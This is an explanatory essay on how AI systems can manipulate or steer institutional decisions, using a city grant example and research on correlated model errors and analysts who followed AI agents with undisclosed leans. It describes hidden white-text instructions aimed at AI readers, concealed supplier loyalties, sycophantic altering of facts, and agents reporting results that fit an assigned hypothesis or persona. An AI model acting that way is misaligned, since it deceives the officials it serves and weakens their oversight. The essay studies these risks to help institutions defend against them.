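# Protecting institutional decisions from manipulation by AI systems

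## What does it mean to protect the integrity of an institution's decisions?

Governments, courts, companies and committees make decisions by following procedures. Someone raises a question, staff gather evidence and write options, an authorised person or body picks one, and other people carry it out. AI systems now do part of this work. Many are large language models, which are trained on very large amounts of text and can summarise documents, answer questions and write drafts. Some run as AI agents, which carry out tasks in several steps using tools such as code, email or databases. Institutions often rent these systems from a supplier, the company that develops the system or sells access to it.

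Anyone who prepares a decision has some influence over it, as clerks and consultants did long before software. Much of this influence is welcome, since a council that took no advice would decide badly. The difficulty is distinguishing influence that leaves a decision the institution's own from influence that takes it away.

### One decision from start to finish

Imagine a city council that must choose whether to extend a grant programme for neighbourhood groups. The money runs out in June.

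An AI system can influence a city's decision about whether to extend a programme at several stages. First, an official sets the question. "Should the city extend the programme?" calls for a yes or no, while "How should the city spend two million on its neighbourhoods?" makes the programme compete with libraries and street lighting. If an AI system drafts the brief, the official may never notice that there was a choice between the two wordings. Staff then gather evidence. Three hundred groups have filed reports, the system condenses them into four pages, and nobody on the council will notice what was left out. The system also frames the options: extend in full, close, or extend at half the budget. People tend to judge an option by comparing it with the others, so half the budget looks moderate. An official recommends it, perhaps in a paragraph that the system wrote, and the council approves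 it as item nine on a long agenda. The city then carries out the decision through letters, payments and eligibility checks. At this stage, an AI agent that screens applications too strictly can shrink a programme that the council has just voted to continue.

The council has formal authority, the right to decide, and uses it at one of these six stages. Real authority, or effective control over the outcome, can lie at any of the others. This is partly because of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without the checking one would give other sources. A councillor who would phone a junior analyst about an odd figure may accept the same figure from software. Because the fault is in the human checking, it does no harm when the output happens to be sound, which makes it hard to notice.

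### Decision integrity

A decision has integrity when accountable people make it on the basis of the institution's own aims, rules and evidence, free of influence the institution has not recognised. The last condition still allows open lobbying. The football league that receives a third of the grant money can lobby the council as hard as it likes, provided the councillors know who is speaking and what the league stands to gain, because they can then discount its case and decide for themselves.

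"Decision integrity" is a new term, and its users do not quite agree on what it means. Muhammad Irfan, a deepfake researcher writing in the Australian Institute of International Affairs' *Deepfakes Are Becoming a Decision-Security Problem*, uses it for an institution's ability to keep a correct shared understanding of reality when false but plausible information enters channels it trusts. He would test whether people and AI tools still agree, under attack, on what is happening, who has authority and which action that authority covers. Haynes (2026), in *Decision integrity under attack*, treats it as part of business continuity, the planning that keeps an organisation running through a crisis. He notes that an AI-enabled attack can degrade decisions while operations appear normal. Unlike in a power cut or a ransomware attack, nothing stops working, so nobody starts the recovery plan.

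In the city's case, a summary of the three hundred reports could contain only true sentences and still mislead the council by what it includes and leaves out. Both writers start from attack and falsehood, which is too narrow to cover this.

### Persuasion, manipulation, error and bias

Suppose the council extends the programme because a briefing told it to. Four quite different things may have happened.

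The briefing may have persuaded the council honestly, with attendance figures, costs and a comparison with a similar city, all of which the councillors could check and reject. Or the system may have misread a table and reported 4,100 participants when there were 1,400. Plain errors like this have no consistent direction, so the next one may count against the programme. Where a right answer exists, bias is error that consistently favours the same side. Where several answers are defensible, a lean is a system's consistent tendency to favour one of them, whatever the cause. Every recommendation from a leaning system may be defensible on its own, so a reviewer can find the lean only by looking across many cases.

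Manipulation influences people by deceiving them or exploiting weaknesses in their judgement, rather than by giving them reasons they can weigh. For example, someone might invent a deadline in a briefing to hurry a vote, or open the briefing with a photograph of a child to distract readers from the costs.

Philosophers dispute what makes such influence objectionable. Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019), in *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation*, grant that manipulation can cost people money but find the deeper harm in the loss of autonomy. On their account, manipulation is distinctive because it is hidden. Someone who persuades offers arguments or incentives in the open. Someone who coerces removes every acceptable option but one, yet the victim knows it and can say so afterwards. A manipulator interferes with the target's decision-making in a way the target does not see. Manipulation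 does not require falsehood, since a true fact can be used to exploit a known weakness. The resulting choice need not be bad either. An official who hides the weak applications so that the council picks the best has still manipulated the council, even if every member would have chosen the same way after seeing the full list.

Susser and colleagues also require that someone intends to hide the influence. This fits AI systems awkwardly, because a system trained to please users may flatter an official into agreement although no person planned it. Other philosophers reject the requirement that the influence be hidden, since a blatant guilt trip also seems manipulative. They define manipulation as influencing someone without caring whether that person receives good reasons. For an institution, the means of influence matter most. A council can check a briefing for invented deadlines, but if it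 had to prove what someone intended or what happened inside a model, it could rarely object to anything. Legal definitions of manipulation differ from both accounts.

### Lawful influence that turns an institution from its purpose

Accounts of manipulation concern individuals, but an institution can stray from its purpose without anyone in it being manipulated. Political theorists call this institutional corruption, a concept they developed to analyze campaign money and drug-company funding.

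Lessig (2013), in *Institutional Corruption Defined*, describes institutional corruption as a systemic and strategic influence, legal or even ethical by present standards, that diverts an institution from its purpose or weakens its ability to achieve it. Lessig, a legal scholar, compares this influence to a magnet that turns a compass needle away from north without breaking the compass. "Systemic" means regular and predictable. "Strategic" means that others use the influence to achieve the deviation, so ordinary laziness does not count. The influence is usually money, but Lessig thinks ideology could corrupt a judiciary without any payment. He does not assume that institutional corruption is always wrong, since by his definition the *Washington Post* corrupted the Nixon presidency, which few people regret.

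Dennis Thompson, who began this line of work in the 1990s, used as his model the Keating Five, five United States senators who improperly intervened in a regulatory process for a businessman who had contributed to their campaigns. Senators are supposed to raise funds and help constituents, and at least some of the five seem not to have had a bribe-taker's motives. *Theories of Institutional Corruption* (Thompson 2018) breaks such cases into three elements. First, the institution or its officer gains something the role legitimately needs. Second, the other side mainly gets access, a better chance than others have to exert influence, rather than any particular favour. Third, the link between the gain and the access tends to subvert the institution's procedures, whether or not anyone has a bad motive.

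A supplier's contract with the city can fit this pattern closely. The city gets cheap analysis that it needs, and the supplier gets a role in drafting decisions that no other company has. Whether that amounts to corruption depends on the third element of Thompson's scheme, and most contracts may well pass. But because the institution needs what it gains, a reformer who removes the source must find a replacement. A city that switches off its AI system will have nobody to read its three hundred reports.

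Thompson deliberately departs from Lessig. Public bodies have several purposes and argue about them, so he thinks only a legitimate procedure can settle what those purposes are. He therefore considers damage to the procedure more basic than failure to reach a goal. If nobody has settled whether the city's grants exist to reduce loneliness or to keep clubs alive, an AI-drafted brief that assumes one without saying so changes the standard everyone will later use to judge the decision.

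### Four origins of influence

An AI system's influence on the council can begin in four places, and they differ in whose aim, if anyone's, it serves.

An institution's decisions can be distorted by a bias in the AI system that nobody chose. The model may rate well-written reports more highly because its training text did, so that a sports club with a paid secretary scores above a bereavement group run from someone's kitchen. Lessig's definition does not cover this case, since no one is using the influence. Thompson notes a term for a similar problem, "corrosion", which the philosopher Seumas Miller applies to damage done without corrupt intent, such as the slow decline of courts after decades of reduced funding.

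Bias in a system's advice can also come from the aims of its supplier or operator (whoever configures and runs the system). Suppose the company that provides the model also sells grant-management software, and the options the model frames for the council keep favouring programmes that need such software. If the company built in that preference and concealed it, the system has a hidden loyalty, meaning a disposition, concealed from the user, to serve the interests of someone other than the institution using it.

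Outsiders can influence a decision through what the AI system reads. An applicant might place a line of white text on a white page instructing any AI reader to describe the project as outstanding. No official sees the line, and the official who reads the summary has no reason to open the original. Irfan gives the example of a fabricated summary that misleads a decision-maker who never sees the source.

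Finally, outside AI systems can approach the staff directly. Irfan mentions a cloned voice that changes a payment approval. In a milder case, an agent might write politely to the programme officer every week on behalf of the football league, with a new argument each time. That may be honest persuasion. Whether it compromises the integrity of the city's decision depends on whether the officer knows that the letters come from one sender with an interest, or thinks they represent the neighbourhood's views.

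The origins can combine, and any of them could produce the same sentence in a briefing. An official who spots a slanted paragraph therefore learns little about what to fix.

### What is there to protect?

On a narrower view, protecting a decision's integrity means ensuring that it fits the institution's aims and evidence. The council's decision meets this standard because the council would have decided otherwise had the reports been worse, and nobody else's interest distorted the result. Lessig's definition is close to this view, since he judges influence by its effects. On a wider view, people in the institution must also deliberate over the decision and be able to answer for it.

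*How AI Destroys Institutions* (Hartzog and Silbey, 2025) takes the wider position furthest. It argues that institutions get their legitimacy and their ability to adapt from people who hold roles, argue with each other and can be held accountable. According to the paper, AI systems erode expertise, isolate people from one another and remove the points in a decision at which someone would reflect or object. Its example is an AI filter that denies medical bills. The patient learns that the cost has gone up but not whether there was a good reason, and staff can no longer question the rule behind the denial or bend it for a hard case. The paper argues that such systems do harm even when they are accurate, because staff lose the skill and standing that the work used to give them, and that when the systems are wrong, somebody also has to repair the damage.

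Hartzog and Silbey present this as the outcome of AI systems working as designed, and they call current systems "a death sentence for civic institutions". That goes further than their evidence. The research they cite on fading skills includes a survey in which knowledge workers reported on their own mental effort, which is weak evidence that collapse is inevitable. Marcus, in *How Generative AI is destroying society*, admires the paper but thinks its argument counts against current generative systems, not every conceivable approach to AI. Hartzog and Silbey also concede that institutions have been fragile and ineffective for some time. The narrower claim, that a decision process can lose something valuable even while its outputs are correct, does not depend on the prediction of collapse.

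The positions differ on the following case. The system advises the council to extend the programme but drop its after-school strand. The advice is right given the city's aims and the evidence, and nobody has tampered with anything. The council approves it. In September a parent asks why the after-school money has gone, and no one at city hall can explain.

On the narrower position, the only loss is courtesy towards the parent, and there is a serious argument for this view. Councils approve bridges without being able to follow the load calculations. If every member had to understand every ground for a decision, little would get built, and deliberation can also talk a committee out of a correct answer. But an engineer understood the bridge calculation, signed it, and will come and explain it, whereas nobody can do this for the after-school cut. The council also trusts the engineer because of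 a licence and a record of bridges that stand, while the city in September cannot tell its correct advice from the same paragraph produced by a biased system. The narrower position requires somebody to be able to check that the decision matches the evidence. Thompson's point about purposes is also a problem for it, because whoever drafted the question partly fixed "the city's aims".

So the decision was correct but lacked integrity. A decision can also have integrity and be wrong, as when an honest council with careful staff makes a mistake. By including the phrase "through people answerable for it", the definition requires that somebody in the institution be able to give the reasons and defend them, but not that every person who votes can do so.

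Sarker (2026), in *A Mathematical Framework for Legacy, Governance, and Decision Integrity in Enterprise AI*, writes a demand of this sort as a formula. Six capacities of a decision system, each rated from 0 to 1, combine as a geometric mean, and a penalty for unresolved risk *P* reduces the result:

*L* = (*K* × *G* × *H* × *A* × *F* × *J*)^(1/6) × (1 − *P*)

The letters stand for knowledge retention, governance, human oversight, adaptability, feedback learning and fit with the relevant jurisdiction. If human oversight (*H*) is zero, the score is zero however high the other factors are, because Sarker chose to multiply the factors instead of adding them. Sarker offers only synthetic simulations as evidence, so the formula expresses the wider position but doesn't support it.

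### Advisers, lobbyists and software

Human advisers have always had their own leans and paymasters, and some of what worries people about AI is old. Three things do change.

An AI system can influence more of an institution's decisions than a lobbyist can. A lobbyist gets twenty minutes with some of the councillors, whereas a single system can draft the papers for every committee, including the one that reviews the system. Many institutions also use the same system. If four hundred cities use a model that is slightly biased against small groups when it recommends grants, each city sees a defensible recommendation, but together the recommendations shift grant money across the country without a vote on the change. The usual safeguard of asking what the neighbouring city did won't catch the bias, because that city used the same model. Large consultancies already have this effect to some degree,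 but two consultants from one firm will still disagree more often than two copies of a program.

Using an AI system also changes what the adviser has to lose. An official who slants a briefing risks a career, and in many countries lobbyists must register and officials must declare their interests. An AI system has no career and declares no interests. Hartzog and Silbey write that it has "no skin in the game" and contrast it with Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who disobeyed orders and declined to report an apparent American missile launch that turned out to be a computer fault. The supplier does have something to lose, however, and can be given duties. Thompson observes that conflict-of-interest rules address the circumstances in which people act, not their motives. That approach suits software because a city cannot inspect its motives, if it has any, but can ask whether the company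 that supplies the model profits from what the model recommends.

An institution can test an AI system by giving it the same file fifty times with a single detail changed, which no lobbyist would agree to. The comparison is valid only if the supplier doesn't change the model between runs.

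## How can an AI system steer a decision it has no power to make?

A city council that rents an AI system keeps all its legal powers, but using the system can change how much its members know when they vote. An adviser who knows more than the person deciding can end up in control of the decision. Economists modelled this for bosses and their subordinates in the 1990s, and most of the model also applies to software.

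### Formal and real authority

*Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) aims to explain why people with formal authority often lack real authority. For example, shareholders formally control a company's board, but the board may follow the top executives, who often approve whatever the divisions propose.

Their model has a boss and an adviser. Several projects are available, and at first nobody can tell them apart. At least one would do real damage, so neither wants to choose blindly. The boss investigates, and with probability *E* she learns what every project is worth and picks her favourite. The adviser learns the same with probability *e* and recommends his favourite. If the boss has learned nothing, she does best to accept the recommendation, because his favourite is worth something to her on average and a random pick might be the damaging project. The adviser's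 choice therefore goes through when he is informed and she is not, which happens with probability

(1 − *E*) × *e*

Suppose an official checks 20 files in every 100, so *E* is 0.2, and a language model always has a recommendation ready, so *e* is 1. The official then uses her own judgement on 20 files and follows the system's recommendation on the other 80, although she signs all 100. Her share may be smaller still. In the formal model, a check reveals everything that matters about the choice, so an official who opens a file and reads only the system's summary still counts as uninformed.

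Approving unread recommendations need not be laziness. How much the boss checks depends on what checking costs and on how close the adviser's preferences are to hers. Aghion and Tirole measure closeness with a number α between 0 and 1, the share of her best possible benefit *B* that she can expect if the adviser's favourite goes ahead. She checks up to the point where

(1 − α*e*) × *B* = the marginal cost of checking

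The boss gains less from checking when her adviser is better informed or better aligned with her, so she checks less. Suppose the total cost of checking is *B* × *E*²/2. Then *E* = 1 − α*e*, where *e* is the chance that the adviser has an answer and α measures how well his interests match hers. He gets his way with probability α*e*². If he has an answer half the time and α is 0.5, he gets his way in one case in eight. If he always has an answer and α is 0.9, he gets his way in nine cases in ten. The boss is much better off with the second adviser, even though she has given up nearly all her real authority.

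That is a serious argument for letting a good system settle most files, but it assumes that the boss knows α. A city that rents a language model has to guess α, probably from how sensible the output looks. If the city guesses 0.9 when α is really 0.5, it checks only a tenth of the files. It receives 55% of the possible benefit while expecting 91%, and its record of approvals looks the same as it would if α were 0.9.

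One of Aghion and Tirole's reasons for checking less doesn't apply when the adviser is software. A human adviser who expects his boss to overrule him stops making an effort, so they find that a firm does best to leave its managers somewhat overloaded, because an overloaded manager can't interfere much. A language model prepares the file whether or not anyone will check it, so checking less saves the reviewer's time but doesn't make the adviser work harder.

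The right to decide has some value even for a boss who cannot tell the options apart. Aghion and Tirole point out that if one option would be seriously harmful, she can refuse to approve anything until the adviser proves that his proposal is not the harmful one. This works only if she can verify the proof.

### Steering at each stage

Aghion and Tirole call information "hard" if the boss can verify it once she has it, and "soft" if it is only a suggestion. A summary mixes the two. Suppose an AI system gives a councillor a four-page summary of reports from the city's 300 neighbourhood groups. If it mentions that one group taught forty adults to swim, and links to that group's report, she can check the claim in a minute. She can't so quickly check the unstated claim that the other reports contain nothing more important. If 60 of the 300 groups reported a serious problem, a summary of twelve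 groups picked at random would miss all 60 about one time in fifteen, so a single rosy summary proves little about the system that wrote it.

Outsiders can also influence a decision through the documents an AI system reads, as an applicant does by hiding instructions in white text. *Agentic AI’s OODA Loop Problem*, an essay on the security writer Bruce Schneier's website, describes an AI agent's work as the loop that US Air Force colonel John Boyd devised for fighter pilots: observe, orient, decide, act. An attacker can tamper with what the agent observes or corrupt the training data that shapes how it interprets what it reads. Each later step relies on the earlier ones without checking them, so a system can read its inputs accurately, report them faithfully and still mislead. A planted instruction can also outlast the document it came in, because a summary of the agent's earlier work may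 include it. The essay contains no measurements, and its suggestion that present language models may never be safe from planted instructions is a judgement.

An AI system can also steer a decision through the options it presents. *Towards Selection as Power* (de la Chica Rodriguez and Vera Díaz, 2026), by two researchers at the bank Santander, defines selection power as an agent's capacity to shape which options exist, which ones people see and how the reasons for each are presented. The researchers are most worried about omission. Suppose seven options are lawful and the system shows the council three. A councillor who would have preferred a fourth, extending the grants for one year with an outside evaluation, never sees it and votes for half the budget. Every option on the list passes legal review, and the minutes record a free choice. The paper uses the term cosmetic alignment for cases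 like this, where a system meets every procedural requirement while the results drift away from what the institution intended.

An AI system can also influence a decision through the order in which it lists the options and the reasons it gives for them. It can give three reasons for the option it favours and one for each of the others, all of them true. De la Chica Rodriguez and Vera Díaz ran simulated financial scenarios in which software outside the agent generated the candidates and limited the agent's influence over selection. These controls stopped the agent from fixing the outcome outright, but choices still clustered on some options. The simulations had no human decision-makers, so they don't show how much a slanted list influences people.

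When a decision depends on statistics, someone must choose a method. Breznau and colleagues gave 73 research teams identical data and asked whether immigration reduces public support for social policy. The teams' estimates ranged from strongly negative to strongly positive, according to *AI Coding Agents in Social Science* (Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues, 2026), a later study that gave AI agents the same task. The teams differed over which countries to include, how to measure immigration and which statistical model to fit, and most of those choices were defensible. An adviser who makes such choices for a city can therefore change the estimate substantially without making an error that a reviewer could identify.

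Then someone drafts the recommendation, and can accurately describe an estimated gain of 2.9% against a target of 3.5% as either "real progress towards the target" or "gains below the target". People exploited this freedom in wording long before AI. Among the 73 teams, the share of statistical tests that supported the hypothesis explained only about a third of the variation in the conclusions they wrote. An official who receives a finished draft only has to sign it if she accepts its wording, but she must rewrite the paragraph herself to reach the other conclusion, often with less time than the drafter had.

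Flattery steers decisions differently, by pushing users towards what they already think. Earlier research that Alizadeh and colleagues review found that leading models alter factual claims to avoid disagreeing with a user. An official who mentions that she likes the programme and then asks for a neutral assessment may get her own opinion back with better references, and will probably feel less need to check it. Nine councillors who each consult such a system in private could arrive at the meeting with nine different views, each held more confidently than before, without being better informed.

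An AI system can steer decisions through volume alone, even if none of its documents is slanted. Suppose an officer has ten hours a week to check files and each takes half an hour, so she can check twenty. If the city handles 25 applications a week, a system that always has a recommendation ready in effect decides a fifth of them. If faster processing raises the number to 100, the system decides four-fifths, and at 400 it decides 95%, even though no rule has changed. Aghion and Tirole describe a similar effect from urgency, since a boss with a near deadline makes only a cursory check. They add that an adviser who prefers a different option from the boss might gain by submitting late. A briefing that arrives an hour before the meeting limits checking whether or not anyone planned the timing.

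### How small leans add up

One slanted choice rarely decides anything. Several that lean the same way can, and an invented example shows how quickly.

Suppose the city estimates that its grants raised membership of neighbourhood groups by 3.0%, and the council will extend the programme if the figure reaches 3.5%. The city still has four choices of method to make: which years serve as the baseline, which districts serve as the comparison, whether to count groups that closed halfway, and whether to count someone who joined two groups twice. Each choice moves the estimate up or down by 0.4 percentage points. If two choices raise the estimate and two lower it, it stays at 3.0%. If three raise it and one lowers it, it reaches 3.8%. An AI adviser that favours extending the programme therefore needs at least three of the four choices to raise the estimate.

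If each choice is as likely to go one way as the other, three or more go up in 5 of the 16 possible combinations, or 31% of the time. Now let the adviser get its way on each choice with probability 0.86. That is the rate at which experts followed an AI agent's hidden lean in a trial by Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models, according to Lasser (2026), in *Will we soon vote on system prompts for governments?*. The probability of extension becomes

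4 × 0.86³ × 0.14 + 0.86⁴ = 0.90

The average estimate rises from 3.0% to about 4.2%.

The calculated result depends on three assumptions: the four choices are independent, they carry equal weight, and the adviser leans the same way on all of them.

| Assumption | Extension with no lean | Extension when the adviser gets its way 86% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Independent choices, equal weights, one direction | 31% | 90% |
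| The official follows the adviser on all four choices or on none | 50% | 86% |
| One choice moves the estimate by 1.0 point, the others by 0.2 each | 44% | 86% |
| The adviser leans up on two choices and down on two | 31% | 20% |

The last row matters most for telling a lean from noise. A system can have strong habits about method and still do little harm overall if the effects of those habits offset one another. The row with unequal weights is more encouraging than it looks, because an official can take back most of the control by finding the one choice that has most of the weight and making it herself.

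Whether a lean changes the decision also depends on how close the estimate is to the threshold. If the estimate started at 5.5%, the programme would go ahead even if all four choices lowered it, since the lowest possible figure, 3.9%, is still above the threshold. Institutions tend to spend their meetings on close decisions, which a lean can change.

### When everyone on a committee has the same adviser

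Committees are supposed to guard against one person's bad judgement, and in 1785 the Marquis de Condorcet gave the mathematical reason. If each member is more likely to be right than wrong, and members err independently, a majority is more reliable than any single member and grows more reliable as the group gets larger. For example, nine members who are each right 60% of the time reach a correct majority 73% of the time.

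If nine committee members are each right 60% of the time and judge independently, their majority is right about 73% of the time. If all nine follow one adviser that is right 60% of the time, the majority is also right 60% of the time, and the other eight votes add nothing, though the minutes still show nine. The committee loses most of its advantage well before everyone conforms. Suppose four members follow the adviser and five think for themselves. When the adviser is right, only one of the five has to be right, which nearly always happens. When it is wrong, all five have to be right, which happens about 8% of the time. The majority is then right 62% of the time overall, compared with 71% when only two members follow the adviser.

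There is a standard measure of how much independent judgement a group contains. Take *n* views whose errors all have the same variance σ² and the same correlation *r* with one another. The variance of their average is

σ² × (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*) / *n*

With no correlation this would be σ²/*n*. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of independent views:

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)

Nine views with a correlation *r* of 0.5 count as 9/5, or 1.8, independent views. Adding members hardly helps because this number can never exceed 1/*r*, so a committee of 900 with the same correlation would still contain fewer than two independent views.

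The formula describes scatter, so it misses any error that all the members share on every question. If the adviser always overrates sports clubs, averaging the judgments of nine people who believe it does not reduce that error. Members who have read the same sound evidence ought to agree, so agreement does harm only when they make the same mistakes. An adviser that was right 90% of the time would serve the committee better than its own majority vote, which is right 73% of the time. Relying on the adviser becomes a problem when it is no more accurate than the committee would have been without it, or when nobody knows how accurate it is.

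### Do AI systems make the same mistakes?

A committee might try to restore its independence by giving members different AI systems. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured how much independence this provides. Nine models from seven developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, judged whether the first sentence in each of 1,000 pairs implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. Kohli counted the majority answer of 100 human annotators as correct. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.39, which made their nine votes equivalent to 2.2 independent ones. The majority was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for the best single model. Nine models of the same quality with independent errors would have reached about 94%.

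Even when all nine models agreed, they were wrong 9% of the time, compared with a predicted 0.02% for independent voters. Models from different suppliers could still make the same mistakes, and the most correlated pair was Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Asking the models to reason step by step before answering made their errors more alike.

Two features of the study limit how far its findings apply to a committee. The tasks were classification and choosing the better of two answers, and errors may overlap less when systems write long analyses. People also disagreed on many of the sentence pairs, so an "error" sometimes meant siding with a human minority. Kohli estimates that panels of human annotators contain 4.0 to 5.8 effective votes, which is still far from full independence. The estimate treats the annotators as interchangeable, so it allows only a rough comparison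 between people and models.

Larger comparisons also found the overlap that Kohli describes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on about 14,000 multiple-choice questions with three wrong answers each. When two models both erred, they picked the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% for random guessing. Models from the same company agreed slightly more than others, but more accurate models also made more similar errors, even when different companies had developed them. Two cities that each buy the best system on the market may therefore get systems that make many of the same mistakes.

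Kim and colleagues also simulated how this affects people who apply to several institutions. Twenty firms ranked the same applicants for the same job, and each interviewed its top quarter. If the firms had ranked at random, about one applicant in 300 would have got no interviews. When each firm used a randomly chosen language model, about one in five got none. Because every firm had the same vacancy, some of those applicants may have been unsuitable for all of them, and fair rankings would also have left some people without an interview. But an applicant who is ranked low because of a quirk the models share cannot avoid it by applying to another firm.

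An institution that wants a different second opinion needs a way to recognise one. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, compared 38 models by how well a program could compress their answers together. Texts that share patterns compress well together, so poor compression suggests that the models produce text in different ways. Pairs that differed more by this measure shared fewer wrong answers on ten separate tests. The effect is modest, and even the least similar pairs shared more wrong answers than chance would produce, though the excess was about half that of the most similar pairs (0.086 against 0.167). How much the answers differed in meaning, which is what a reader would notice, had almost no relation to how many errors the models shared. Tieman and Markou did not test whether a panel of models chosen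 this way makes better decisions.

### Does AI make analyses uniform?

AI systems that make the same errors on test questions may still analyse a policy differently. Alizadeh and colleagues tested this on the immigration question. They ran two coding agents, Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, twenty times each on the original data and compared the runs with twenty of the human teams.

The agents used a range of methods. Claude Code produced 1,058 estimates, about 53 per run, while Codex averaged 18 and the human teams 16. None of the agents' statistical models matched a human team's on all 174 method decisions the researchers coded. Their results were still close to the human teams' results, and in all three groups most estimates could not be distinguished from zero.

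Alizadeh and colleagues conclude that Codex matched the human teams' diversity and that Claude Code exceeded it. Their figures support this better for the number of analyses than for how much the analyses differed. The overlap in method decisions was typically 0.70 between two Codex analyses, compared with about 0.45 between two human ones. The two agents also resembled each other more than either resembled the human teams. Both agents rarely included Eastern European countries, while a quarter of the human teams did. An institution that had an agent rerun its analysis twenty times would see plenty of variety and might never learn that nearly every run had left out the same region.

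The researchers then tried to steer the agents, in one version by telling the agent that it was a social scientist who believed immigration strongly reduces support for social policy. Both agents used different methods as a result, but their average estimates barely changed, and their verdicts changed no more than chance could explain. Human teams with anti-immigration views, by contrast, had produced slightly more negative estimates than neutral teams.

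In another version, the agents were instructed to explore defensible approaches and select the results that best fitted the hypothesis. Claude Code's estimates again changed little, but the number of runs in which it concluded that the hypothesis was supported rose from 2 out of 20 to 18. For Codex, the number rose only from 3 to 5. The two agents differ so much that neither result is strong evidence about AI agents in general, and Claude Code was following an open request for a slanted answer. But the reader of a report may not know about such a request, and someone who read only Claude Code's conclusions would have seen a near-complete reversal, even though the estimates had barely changed.

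Alizadeh and colleagues attribute the reversal to missing rules. Under the slanted instruction, fewer of Claude Code's plans stated in advance what result would count as support for the hypothesis, and most runs without such a rule ended up supporting it. Their counts suggest that missing rules are only part of the explanation. Eight of the twenty slanted runs did state a rule, and since 18 runs supported the hypothesis, at least six of those eight must have supported it. Only two of the twenty conclusions quoted a rule that the agent had fixed beforehand, so a rule in the plan does little good unless someone checks that the conclusion applies it.

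In other experiments, assigning agents an identity swayed them more easily. In *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths* (2026), agents with pro-immigration and anti-immigration personas explored increasingly different analyses as they worked, then tended to report the ones that suited their persona. When two agents found nearly the same negative estimate, the anti-immigration agent took it as evidence that immigration reduces support for welfare, while the pro-immigration agent took it as a distortion that called for further adjustment. In *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset* (2026), the share of runs that declared a hypothesis supported differed between the personas at the two ends of the study's scale by 34 percentage points on one dataset and 66 on another.

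These results conflict with those of Alizadeh and colleagues, who found that a stated belief had a small effect, and nobody has yet reconciled the two. The results may differ partly because *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths* compared opposing personas with each other, while Alizadeh and colleagues compared one persona with neutral instructions. *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset* found that the choice of model also matters, even among agents with the same persona.

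Whoever writes the standing instructions for an institution's AI systems could influence every analysis those systems produce. Lasser, a researcher at the University of Graz, suggests that a government could make its real priorities easier to inspect by publishing those instructions, writing its constitution into them and even letting citizens vote on them. She also expects decisions to become less varied and warns of a "monoculture" in which one bad instruction causes failures everywhere at once. Publishing the instructions would not reveal a bias that the supplier had trained into the model itself.

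## How far do professionals follow an AI system that leans one way?

The 86% figure in the grants example comes from an experiment on people who analyse data for a living. Anthropic researchers Amaç Herdağdelen, Hailey Joren and Alex Tamkin gave each analyst an AI agent with an undisclosed preference and counted how often the analyst ended up sharing it. They published the results on 27 October 2026 in *Who's Aligned to Whom?*.

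### An agent with an undisclosed side

Sixty-one analysts took part in the trial, according to *Agenții AI pot influența judecata experților*, an account by the Romanian news agency Mediafax. All had experience in causal inference, the branch of statistics that tries to establish whether one thing causes another. Fifty worked with Claude Code and 11 chose to work without an agent. They had to recommend whether a fictional farmers' cooperative should extend or end its advice programme for farms.

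Each analyst had to choose how to measure productivity, how to make the comparison, whether to calculate the effect for every farm in the cooperative or only for those enrolled, and how to weight the data. Each of these four choices had two options that a competent analyst could defend. *Аналитики в 86% случаев принимали решение, к которому их подталкивал ИИ-агент*, a report by the Russian news site The Insider, gives the example of productivity, which could mean harvest per hectare or harvest per unit of input. If a farm doubles its fertiliser to grow slightly more, its harvest per hectare rises but its harvest per unit of input falls.

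A coin toss decided which option the agent would argue for. The researchers told the agents to argue for that option without misstating the data, and to change position if the evidence went against it. They did not tell the analysts that the agents had been assigned a side.

The coin flip did not depend on the analysts' own views, so an analyst who already preferred harvest per hectare was as likely to get an agent that opposed that preference as one that supported it. Analysts who ignored their agents would therefore have agreed with them about half the time.

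### How far the choices moved

The analysts chose their agent's option 86% of the time. It is tempting to subtract 50 and call the effect 36 points, but the effect was twice that. Picture 100 analysts whose agents argue for harvest per hectare and another 100 whose agents argue for harvest per unit of input. If 86 in each group follow their agent, harvest per hectare gets 86 votes in one group and 14 in the other. Switching the agent's side has shifted the result by 72 votes in 100. In general,

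effect of switching the agent's side = 2 × (share who follow) − 1

In *When Do LLMs Model the Right Target?*, a study of how language models set up prediction problems, Zhang and Coston (2026) report that analysts followed their agent most often on the outcome measure, where 92% picked the one it favoured. If the four choices count equally, an average of about 84% followed their agent on the other three.

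Among analysts who had stated a preference before the agent made its case, 60% switched when the agent argued for the other option and 6% switched when it agreed with them. The 6% gives an idea of how often people changed their minds for other reasons, so the agents also influenced analysts who already had an opinion. At these rates, analysts who had stated a view ended up with the agent's option about 77% of the time, less often than the group as a whole. It is unclear whether speaking first protected them, because people who speak up early may know more about the question.

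The table compares these results by the share of analysts who ended up with an option when their agent argued for it and when it argued for something else. The 8% and 14% are averages over both options, calculated from the published rates.

| What the analyst decided | Agent argued for the option | Agent argued for another | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which outcome measure to use | 92% | 8% | 84 |
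| All four choices of method, on average | 86% | 14% | 72 |
| A choice on which the analyst had already stated a view | 94% | 40% | 54 |
| Whether to extend the programme to all farms | 54% | 36% | 18 |

### Why the recommendation moved less

The cooperative would care most about the last row, which is also the least certain. With only 50 analysts, the 18-point gap could be due to chance. If each group had about 25 analysts, the data are consistent with anything from a 9-point effect in the opposite direction to a 45-point effect in the expected one.

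The researchers also tested the recommendation as a whole, including an option to prolong the programme. TecnoAndroid's *Studio Anthropic*, an article on an Italian technology site, gives the p-values, which are the probabilities that chance alone would produce a result at least this strong. The simple comparison gave 0.037. The main model, which took the analysts' characteristics into account, gave 0.069, above the usual limit of 0.05. Both tests were one-tailed, so they looked for an effect only in the direction the researchers expected. That is reasonable when a coin toss has fixed the agent's side in advance, but a test for effects in either direction would roughly double both values, putting both above 0.05.

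According to Mediafax, the researchers say the effect was weaker because the recommendation depended more closely on the numerical result and on the efficiency threshold the programme had to reach.

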